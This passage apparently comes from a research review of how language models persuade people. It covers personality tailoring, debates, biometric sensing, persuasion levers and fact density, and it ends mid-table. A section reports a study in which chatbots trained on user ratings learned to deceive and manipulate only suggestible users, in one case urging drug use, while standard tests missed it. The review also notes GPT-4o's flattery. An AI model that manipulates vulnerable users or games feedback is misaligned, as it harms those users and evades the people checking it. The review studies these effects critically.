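The probes may have picked up something other than personality. In one conversation, the neuroticism score fell to the bottom of the scale when the person agreed to donate, and the agreeableness score dropped sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. Personality doesn't change from one sentence to the next, so the probes were probably measuring, at least in part, how well the conversation was going.

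The most striking result in Jaipersaud and colleagues' paper is hard to interpret. They flagged everyone whom the probes scored as very disagreeable or very neurotic, and by the third to fifth turn this identified a large share of the people who would not be persuaded. That could mean that such people resist persuasion, but it could equally mean that people who have already decided not to donate sound disagreeable. High agreeableness and low neuroticism did not identify donors well.

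A running estimate of someone's resistance could be more useful to a persuader than knowing their personality, because it would show when to change approach. But the experiment doesn't establish that persuasive models make or use such an estimate. It probed a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, as it read transcripts of conversations it hadn't taken part in. A better test would probe the model doing the persuading, alter the numbers inside it that represent the reader's personality, and see whether its arguments change.

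### Whether the text fits, and whether fit persuades

Matz and colleagues tested messages that GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote for particular kinds of reader, in seven studies with 1,788 people. Their instructions to the models were minimal, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They suggest that a model might be good at this because human writers tend to use arguments that they themselves would find persuasive, and because a model has learned from far more kinds of expression than any one author could read.

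In the first study, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for each end of a personality trait, and marked on a scale which was more effective. More extraverted people leaned more towards the advertisement for extraverts. The same held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness, and a second study with 471 people gave the same pattern with smaller effects. There, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.29 standard deviations further towards the advertisement for extraverts. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference. Similarly, the pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the advantage of matched political advertisements.

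These two studies measured preferences between advertisements, which people could express without changing their opinion of anything. The scale also compared each advertisement with its opposite, the comparison that makes tailoring look most effective. As with the crossword app on Facebook, a single advertisement could still have been the best choice for everyone.

The next study tested messages about sneakers, exercise and climate policy. For climate, ChatGPT wrote appeals to different moral values. One appeal, for readers who value loyalty, included the phrase "standing up for the people and places that you love", and another was about creating a fair and just world. Participants divided 100 points among the appeals, which again measured which message they thought better. Later studies used other measures, and Matz and colleagues conclude from the whole series that personalized messages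 also shaped attitudes and intended behaviour. Those outcomes are closer to persuasion, but what people intend just after reading an advertisement doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

Simchon and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. Before showing the versions to anyone, they checked whether they differed, using software trained to predict a text's appeal to open people. The predicted appeal of GPT-3's versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's, so the newer model was much better at tailoring text to this trait.

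About 800 people then rated each model's advertisements for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. With GPT-3, the gain from a closer match between reader and advertisement fell just short of statistical significance. With ChatGPT the gain was significant, but each standard deviation of mismatch lowered an advertisement's rating by only about 0.03 points. For human-written advertisements, which the researchers had tested first, the drop was 0.07 to 0.08 points. That larger drop may partly reflect subject matter, because the human-written advertisements covered different subjects and open people may care more about some causes than others. The models rewrote the same advertisement for both audiences, so only the style varied.

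To show how a small effect could matter in an election, Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 people and estimated that tailoring would persuade another 2,490 of them. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement rose past the middle of the scale, whether or not their opinion or vote changed. The researchers defend this measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness had a correlation of .41 with attitudes or intentions, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

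So the second step looks sound, because by early 2023 models could write recognizably different messages for different personalities when given one line of instruction. These studies provide much weaker evidence for the third step, since most of it is people's judgements of the messages.

### GPT-4 in a debate, with and without a profile

Advocates of this view often cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues because it measured opinions before and after a live debate. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States, who first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. They then randomly assigned each person a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. The written debate lasted about ten minutes and consisted of an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with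 the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind saw the participant's answers to the personal questions. The researchers used debates between two people without personal data as the baseline.

| Opponent | Saw the participant's profile | Odds of ending closer to the opponent's side |
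|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline |
| Human | Yes | Somewhat lower, but within the range of chance |
| GPT-4 | No | About a fifth higher, but within the range of chance |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) |

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one. Because both the persuader and the information differ, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the profile. It is also an increase in the odds of agreement, not in the share of people who changed their minds. If 30% of those who debated a human without a profile ended up agreeing with their opponent, an 81% rise in the odds would bring that to about 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

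Salvi and colleagues also report that when GPT-4 with a profile and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure restates the odds of 1.81 to 1 as a probability (1.81 / 2.81 = 64.4%), so it is not additional evidence.

Comparing the two bottom rows shows what the profile added. If the estimates are taken at face value, the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.81 divided by 1.2). In the example with 30%, GPT-4 would persuade 34% of people without the profile and 44% with it, so most of its advantage over humans would come from the profile. This is the best evidence for the whole chain from any experiment on opinions, and if it is right, tailoring matters a great deal.

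That comparison is uncertain. The result with a profile was statistically significant and the result without one was not, but this doesn't mean that the difference between them was significant. With only about 150 debates in each condition, the estimated advantage for GPT-4 with a profile ranges from modest to huge, and the difference between the two conditions is even less certain. Larger experiments with written messages, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* and *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no clear advantage for tailoring.

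Seeing a profile did not make people more persuasive. This suggests that models may be better than humans at using such information, but the humans had only about ten minutes to read the profile, work out what it implied and write three statements. GPT-4 could do all of this in seconds. A campaigner with an afternoon to prepare might have done better.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 exploited anyone's psychology. The profile contained six demographic facts but no fears, habits or personality scores. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4 may have focused on discipline and cost with a conservative, and on bullying with a young parent. That would be tailoring arguments to readers' traits without exploiting their psychology, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two.

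### A chatbot that reads the body

A profile is fixed before the conversation starts, whereas Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured people's physical reactions during it. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils. They each chose four of their own opinions, on subjects such as education or the cost of living, and discussed every one aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences.

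In two of the four conversations, the model received data after each turn on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with the resting average for each. Participants learned about this only halfway through. They wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell from the equipment which conversations these were.

People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%). The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 1 to 18). If the true effect is near the middle of that range, reading someone's pulse adds more to a conversation's persuasive effect than most political messages achieve in total. An effect that large is a reason to doubt the result until more people have been tested.

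The sample was only 24 people, all recruited through university channels. Each person discussed a different opinion in each conversation, so some of the difference could come from the topics. Wei and colleagues did account for the same people appearing several times in the data, and adjusting for initial opinion strength and conversation order hardly changed the estimate.

A more basic problem is that when the sensing was on, the researchers also told the model to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. When the sensing was off, they removed both the sensor data and the instruction, so the instruction alone could explain the extra persuasion.

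In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges compared replies written with and without the instruction and the data. They saw adaptation to the person's emotions in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the data. Adding the data to the instruction therefore visibly changed the text. But the judges were assessing emotional adaptation, not persuasion, and a model can adapt to an emotion the person doesn't have. The researchers warn against concluding that the model identified people's feelings correctly.

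The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation. In an average conversation, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with the sensing on, against 92% with it off, so the chatbot was asking less and asserting more. If people respond to a more assertive speaker, that is a bias most readers share, and the same change of style might have worked on everyone without any sensor. An experiment could easily settle this by keeping the instruction but feeding the model a recording of someone else's pulse. If people were still persuaded as much, the effect did not depend on their own bodily responses.

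The study also gives reason to be cautious about the ratings that Matz and Simchon relied on. After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness between the two kinds of conversation shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear change in how far their opinions moved. Disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. One participant thought the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept the same opinion.

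### Targeting that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone told the model to tailor its messages or gave it the information to do so. More worryingly, a model could learn during training to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies train chatbots partly on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The researchers simulated this by training chatbots to get better feedback from users played by another language model, in settings that included therapy-like conversations, travel booking and advice about risky habits. Some chatbots learned to deceive users or to encourage whatever they seemed to want. In one conversation, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to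 get through the week.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, models learned to recognize those users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with the rest.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose that 98% of users rate an honest reply 7 out of 10 and a flattering, harmful one 2. The other 2% are suggestible and rate the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. A chatbot could behave in three ways.

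| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 6.96 |
| Flattering with everyone | 2.14 |
| Flattering with suggestible users, honest with the rest | 7.04 |

Training can teach a model to flatter only suggestible users, even when flattering everyone rates so badly on average that a company watching the average would expect training to remove flattery. The model tries out different replies, and training makes well-rated replies more likely in conversations like the ones where they earned the rating. If suggestible users write differently from others, flattery becomes more likely after messages like theirs and less likely after everyone else's. This selective flattery earns a higher average rating than flattering everyone or no one, and training can produce it without any concept of manipulation or plan to exploit anyone.

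Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, and that gain disappears if the model can't tell the two groups apart. The model loses 5 points for each ordinary user it mistakes for a suggestible one and gains 4 for each suggestible user it identifies. Because ordinary users far outnumber suggestible ones, targeting raises the average in this example only if the model misclassifies fewer than about 1.6% of ordinary users, even when it identifies every suggestible one. Learned targeting therefore depends on the first step of the argument, the ability to infer people's traits from what they write. As models get better at this, smaller groups become worth targeting.

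Manipulation that targets only susceptible users is also hard to notice. A tester who plays an ordinary user sees honest replies, and an average over all users hides a change in 2% of conversations. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and harmful replies often missed the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to screen out manipulative conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

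The obvious weakness is that the study had no human participants. The researchers wrote some of the simulated users to be suggestible, and a language model playing such a character may signal it far more clearly than a real person would. Real people also do not divide neatly into two groups, since the same person may be easily flattered about their poetry and immovable about their health.

Some evidence from real users supports the first half of the mechanism. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is what we would expect if people reward flattery. But the updated model flattered users in general, so it isn't an example of a model picking out the few susceptible users.

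No published experiment seems to have tested on real people whether training a chatbot on user ratings makes it treat suggestible users differently. Researchers would need to train one chatbot on real users' ratings and another without them, then measure whether the first treats people differently according to their scores on an earlier, independent test of suggestibility. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from December 2025, a researcher at the AI Security Institute pointed to reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories linked to AI, and called the understanding of the causal links "still quite immature". Such cases can show that a chatbot went along with a vulnerable person, but not whether it would have treated anyone else differently.

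The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained mostly told suggestible users what they wanted to hear, whereas a persuader on a disputed question has to change people's minds. If a company or campaign trained a model on whether people's opinions changed, the training would also reward tailoring the approach to the reader, provided that different people responded best to different approaches. If one approach worked best on nearly everyone, the model would learn to use that approach instead.

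## The case that models exploit biases most readers share

A persuader whose techniques work on nearly everyone does not need a profile of each reader. Advertisers and campaigners have long relied on a handful of such techniques, and the text from which language models learn is full of them. If models persuade this way, they use much the same techniques on a retired conservative as on a student, which would explain why profiles have added so little to persuasion in the larger experiments. But the view that models persuade with facts explains this result equally well, so only evidence about the techniques themselves can distinguish the two views.

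The table lists seven suspected levers, with a line that a model might write for each when arguing for a congestion charge.

| Lever | Why it might work on most readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | "A Nobel laureate supports the charge." |
| Social proof | People take their cue from what others think or do | "Most of your neighbours have come round to it." |
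| Scarcity | People want what they may soon lose | "The council votes on Friday. There won't be another chance." |
| Confident tone | Certainty sounds like knowledge | "This will completely transform the city." |
| Fluent prose | Text that reads easily feels true | "Fewer cars. Cleaner air. Safer streets." |
| Flattery | People like those who admire them | "You've thought about this more than most." |
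| Warmth | People listen to those who seem to care | "I can hear how much this worries you." |

Several of these are often sensible guides. If most transport engineers support the charge, their agreement is evidence that it works. An appeal to authority exploits readers' psychology when it would persuade them just as much if the expert knew nothing about traffic. Counting the experts cited in a text can't show whether it would.

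### Advertisements built on general principles

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested personality matching first and general principles second. In the first experiment, 400 people compared ads by a language model with ads by human experts, both written for people high in openness or neuroticism. People with the matching personality chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie.

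The second experiment, with 800 people, dropped personality and used four principles: authority, consensus (also called social proof), scarcity and cognition (roughly, how easily people can process the message). People preferred the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time. The figure was 63.0% for authority and 62.5% for consensus, so scarcity and cognition averaged about 55% if each principle had the same number of choices.

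The human experts used the same principle as the model they competed with, so the experiment measured who wrote the better appeal to authority, not whether appealing to authority helps. The model could have won 63% of the choices even if such appeals put readers off, as long as the human versions put them off more. The result therefore doesn't show that models do better with shared biases than with individual traits.

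The second experiment added images, and participants' comments suggest that they liked the model's aspirational messages and the way its pictures fitted its stories. Better pictures could therefore explain the improvement from 51% to 59%. Both experiments measured only which advertisements participants preferred.

In a better design, the model and the human would each write one advertisement with the appeal to authority and one without it, and each participant would see only one advertisement. Comparing responses to the model's two versions would show how much the appeal adds.

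### What sets a model's prose apart

Other researchers have compared what models and people write to look for what makes it persuasive. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) reanalysed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument for it. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus wrote some of the arguments and people wrote the others. The two sets were about equally persuasive.

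The model's arguments had more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary than the human arguments. They also used more moral language, both positive (care, fairness) and negative (harm, cheating), but their emotional tone was no more positive or negative.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models persuade through fluent prose. Carrasco-Farré cites research in which easier texts tended to persuade more, so the model's difficult prose should have made it less persuasive. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that difficult prose might instead help by making the writer seem expert. Either could be right. But if easy and difficult prose both count as exploiting a bias, any text a model writes will qualify, and pointing to the bias won't explain why the text persuades.

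The models' arguments used more complexity and moral language than the human-written ones, but the two were equally persuasive. This suggests that these features do not strongly increase persuasiveness, unless the human writers had some other advantage that offset them.

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides a record of human arguments that worked, because users who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) had three models reply to such posts and compared the results with human comments. The models' replies repeated words more often and expressed more emotion, especially trust and anticipation. They were also more respectful and positive, gave more explicit justifications, and stayed closer to the style of the original post.

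Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, ran a similar comparison using software that detects nine kinds of social signal, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or stressing similarity. Nearly every reply from the models expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. But trust was the second rarest of the nine signals in human comments that had earned a delta for changing someone's mind. Those comments shared knowledge and stressed similarity more often than other human comments did.

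The models also echoed the poster. When a post expressed conflict, for example, successful commenters tended to express it too, and GPT-3.5 matched the signals in posts even more closely than those commenters did. Earlier research on the forum had linked this kind of matching to changed minds, so it is a more plausible means of persuasion than the courteous opening.

Dönmez and Falenska then asked crowdworkers which reply was more likely to change the poster's view. The crowdworkers chose the model's in 83% of cases, but no poster ever read the models' replies, because the posts dated from before 2016. An onlooker may admire a tactful reply that the person being contradicted would find irritating or ignore. The three models were also small or old (Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5), and newer ones may write differently.

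### Words of conviction

The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to linking a feature of the text with its effect. In the main study, 1,242 people took part as quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Before each answer, most of them chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted.

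Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude promoted it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points for wrong answers and 3.5 points for right answers, where there was little room for improvement.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the extreme of a scale. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree, and hedges, such as "maybe", express caution. Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders, but fewer boosters and hedges.

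The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much each of five measured features contributed to Claude's 7.9-point lead. For maximizers, they multiplied how much more often Claude used them by how much more often quiz takers complied when a persuader used more of them. Maximizers accounted for 1.4 points, a little under a fifth of the lead, and were the only statistically significant contributor. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, since Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and humans 14, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

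Participants were randomly assigned to chat with Claude, so its heavier use of maximizers is a real difference between the persuaders. Maximizers were also correlated with compliance, but they may not have caused it, because persuaders were not randomly assigned to use them.

In a hypothetical set of 200 chats, half contain a good argument, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half contain a poor one, which succeeds 30% of the time. The persuader writes "absolutely" in 80 of the chats with a good argument but only 20 of the others, because people sound surer when they have a better case. Even if the word has no effect on anyone, the 100 chats that contain it will include 54 successes (48 from good arguments and 6 from poor ones), and the 100 chats without it only 36. An analyst who could count words but not judge arguments would conclude that "absolutely" raised the success rate by 18 percentage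 points.

Liu and colleagues give a similar warning, and note that they counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them. In their follow-up study, another model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study. The researchers suggest that something else in DeepSeek's messages made them less persuasive.

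Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly a point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. If people do trust a fluent, confident stranger too much, they seem to become somewhat less trusting once they notice the stranger is wrong.

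Later evidence makes words of conviction look even less important to models' persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with tournament-winning laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in conversations about British policy. The models were more persuasive than all of these groups, yet used fewer maximizers and boosters. They also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce their lead.

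That does not fully rule out confident tone, because a sentence such as "The charge will cut traffic by a fifth" sounds certain without any intensifier. A text with few hedges and many flat assertions may seem more authoritative to readers than one full of "totally". To test this, researchers would have to write each argument in a confident and a tentative version and randomly assign readers to one of them.

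### Measuring manipulative techniques and their effects separately

Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation of Gemini, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured how often the model tries manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change minds or behaviour, because a model may use a tactic often with no effect or rarely with great effect. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls the first measure propensity and the second efficacy.

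On public policy, instructions that more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues did not make the model significantly more persuasive. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the shared-bias view, in which more appeals to fear, guilt or suspicion make a model more persuasive. It is weaker evidence on whether a confident tone or a warm manner persuades readers. Those wouldn't necessarily count as manipulative cues, so both versions of the model may have used them.

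The evaluation also covered simulated investments and preferences between dietary supplements. King reports that the model was least effective on health, and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Most people can share a bias that affects their judgment only on some subjects. Someone who knows nothing about investing may defer to a confident adviser but ignore the same adviser about vitamins they have taken for years. An effect found with quiz questions or advertisements is therefore weak evidence that the same effect occurs in arguments about immigration or taxes.

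Models seem to use faulty reasoning no more often than people do. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found fallacies in about one turn in six from humans and models alike in conversations on societal issues. If models can persuade only susceptible people, as the title states, then they are not exploiting biases that most readers share. The people whose opinions shifted tended to be more agreeable and extraverted, to trust language models more, and to score higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. The last finding is odd if models rely on mental shortcuts, because people who enjoy thinking usually pay more attention to the arguments. These are correlations, though, and people who enjoy thinking may simply have engaged more with the conversation.

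### Arguing back less with a machine

People may also respond differently to the same text when they believe a machine wrote it.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded.

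Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI is harder to persuade than a human. People in pilot studies rated it that way, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't truly hold an opinion. People who see no hope of persuading an AI may not bother to defend their own view. Coming up with objections normally protects an opinion, so people who stop doing so become easier to persuade.

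This effect is psychological because it has nothing to do with the merit of the reasons, and a model can benefit from it without intention or skill. The same model wrote to both groups, so better arguments or faster replies can't easily explain the difference. It is less certain that the difference arises because people counterargue less. They may argue less because they expect to fail, as Tomaino proposes, or because they already find the other side more convincing. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some participants to write down their objections, whatever they believe about their partner. If reduced counterarguing is the reason, the AI's advantage should shrink among them.

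Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Most people also care little about when others exercise, but someone who feels strongly about abortion may argue with anything that contradicts them, including a chatbot they think they can't persuade.

People may also think of fewer objections to a model's arguments because its long, nearly instant replies leave them less time. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it separately from the quantity of information. Long replies might also persuade by giving an impression of many arguments.

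Labels that disclose AI authorship might make readers easier to persuade, if believing that a machine is talking has that effect. Regulators and platforms usually hope that labels will put readers on their guard. The evidence so far does not strongly support either expectation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated reduces their effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognized that it was an AI.

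Labels seem to affect what people think of a message. Dönmez and Falenska cite research in which readers often found AI-written vaccination messages more persuasive than human ones, except when the messages carried an AI label. In the advertising experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, participants who correctly spotted the AI's advertisement were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it, though some may have disliked the advertisement first and guessed its origin afterwards. In the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, telling people about the sensors changed their ratings more clearly than their opinions.

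The findings on labels and Tomaino's result may be compatible. A label on a leaflet or post can't discourage readers from arguing with the author, since they had no opportunity to do so. In a conversation, knowing that the partner is an AI could both lower trust and discourage objections, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Which effect is larger would then depend on the subject and on how much the person already trusts AI.

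### Warmth and attachment

People trust a friend's advice partly because of the friendship, so a chatbot they grow fond of might persuade them with arguments they would reject from a stranger. Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots likeable, whether or not they want to persuade anyone.

There is little evidence on whether warmth persuades people within a single conversation. In 71% of the human conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories with the people who were hardest to convince. Still, if rapport had a strong effect on persuasion over ten or fifteen minutes, some advantage would probably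 have appeared.

Attachment takes longer to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied it in a trial with the UK's AI Security Institute. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and tool-like to very warm, by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal activations or subtracting it. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, described experiences they claimed to have had and showed an interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

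The table shows the average difference between the warm and the tool-like versions on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus tool-like |
|---|---|
| Found the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (within the range of chance) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |
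| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Moderately warm versions created the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. As the novelty faded, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, even as people's sadness at the end of conversations grew.

Reliance is the outcome closest to persuasion, because the measure included acting on the model's advice and using information it provided. But the measure also included wanting to discuss problems with the model, and the difference in reliance was small. The topic of conversation had a larger effect, with personal and emotional subjects raising reliance by 8.6 points compared with British politics.

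Participants changed their opinions about AI consciousness, and repeated contact seems to matter, because the change did not appear a month after a single conversation. This is still poor evidence that attachment makes people easier to persuade in general. The warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which is directly relevant to whether AI is conscious. Participants may have taken those claims as evidence, as they might have if a colder chatbot had said the same things every day.

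Kirk and colleagues did not report whether people who had grown attached to a model became easier for it to persuade on other subjects. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* likewise treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities. Researchers could test for a link by having people spend a month with either a warm or a tool-like model, then having both models give the same arguments about an unrelated policy. For now, the idea that companion chatbots persuade through attachment is plausible but untested. Attachment can't explain the persuasive effects in most experiments, because participants talked only once, for a few minutes, to a chatbot they had never used before.

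## The case that models persuade with facts and arguments

Some researchers think that language models persuade mainly by giving people new information, which can change someone's mind even if the model knows nothing about their weaknesses. Suppose a resident opposes a congestion charge because she expects it to push traffic onto her street. A model might tell her that when another city introduced a charge, traffic fell just outside the zone as well as inside it. That could change her mind without her personality or the model's tone playing any part.

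In Bayesian updating, an idealized account of how evidence should change beliefs, how far someone should move depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if their belief were false than if it were true. Someone who is 80% sure of a belief holds it at odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if the belief is false halves the odds to 2 to 1, which lowers their confidence to 67%. Evidence they have already taken into account should not change their confidence again. Persuading someone this way therefore takes facts that bear on their reasons and that they haven't heard, which a language model can supply on almost any subject.

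Many psychologists and political scientists doubt that people respond this way to facts and arguments on subjects they care about. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people accept or reject facts depending on whether they suit their side, so a persuader should do better with appeals to identity, values or emotion. Two large sets of experiments have compared these approaches. One gave models different persuasive strategies, and the other removed components of an effective persuader one at a time.

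### Eight strategies compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 19 models and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part; the count of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people once for each experiment they joined. Participants answered three questions about a position on scales from 0 to 100, explained their view, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that argued for the position, and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg also led the later experiments with elite debaters and canvassers.

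The researchers gave the model instructions that participants couldn't see, and randomly chose one of eight strategies for each conversation. The table shows how much each strategy added to the persuasive effect of simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, averaged over the experiments. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

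| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference from plain instruction (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Switch freely between the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
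| Storytelling | Tell stories with emotional detail | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's values and appeal to them | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before making a case | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information strategy had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the plain instruction's 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, although both have changed minds when human canvassers used them.

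These results count against both of the other views. The norms strategy, which relies almost entirely on social proof, added nothing on average. Moral reframing, which tailors the argument to the person, reduced persuasion by almost a point. Giving the model information about the reader added less than half a point. Even the mixture, which let the model choose whatever it judged strongest, did worse than facts alone.

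The study compared the strategies only as a language model carries them out. When the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations, the assigned strategy was usually the most prominent one, so the models broadly followed their instructions. But being listened to by a machine may not mean much to people. The deep-canvassing instructions also told the model to hold back its evidence until it understood the person's view, and participants could leave after two turns. This delay may explain some of that strategy's poor result.

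The information strategy also included more than facts. Its instructions were to cite expert opinions, use analogies, answer common misconceptions and present information "clearly and authoritatively". Deference to experts and to a confident tone are two of the biases that models might exploit, so the strategy's success can't be credited to the facts alone. This objection is somewhat weakened by the debate strategy, whose instructions also suggested appeals to authority, yet which usually persuaded less than the information strategy. The exception was the first round of conversations, where the debate strategy gained 2.0 points over the plain instruction and the information strategy gained 1.4, although the debate strategy used a third fewer claims.

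### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to identify every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. On 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.87. A conversation's information density is the number of these claims it contains, whether true or false.

Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more (correlation 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. With only eight strategies in four rounds of conversations, the correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The per-claim estimate is more precise, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

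Because the researchers assigned strategies at random, participants' stubbornness can't explain the link between factual claims and persuasion. But the strategies changed other things besides the facts. Adding claims also doesn't always make a message more persuasive. In the third experiment, the norms strategy produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but was 0.9 points less persuasive. For that strategy, the researchers instructed the model to use statistics about public support and endorsements from respected figures. A fact-checker can verify these, but they are weak evidence of whether a policy would work.

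The table compares four of the models when they used the information strategy in the third experiment. The last column is participants' average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) | "I feel like I learned a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.9 | 10.4 | 72 |
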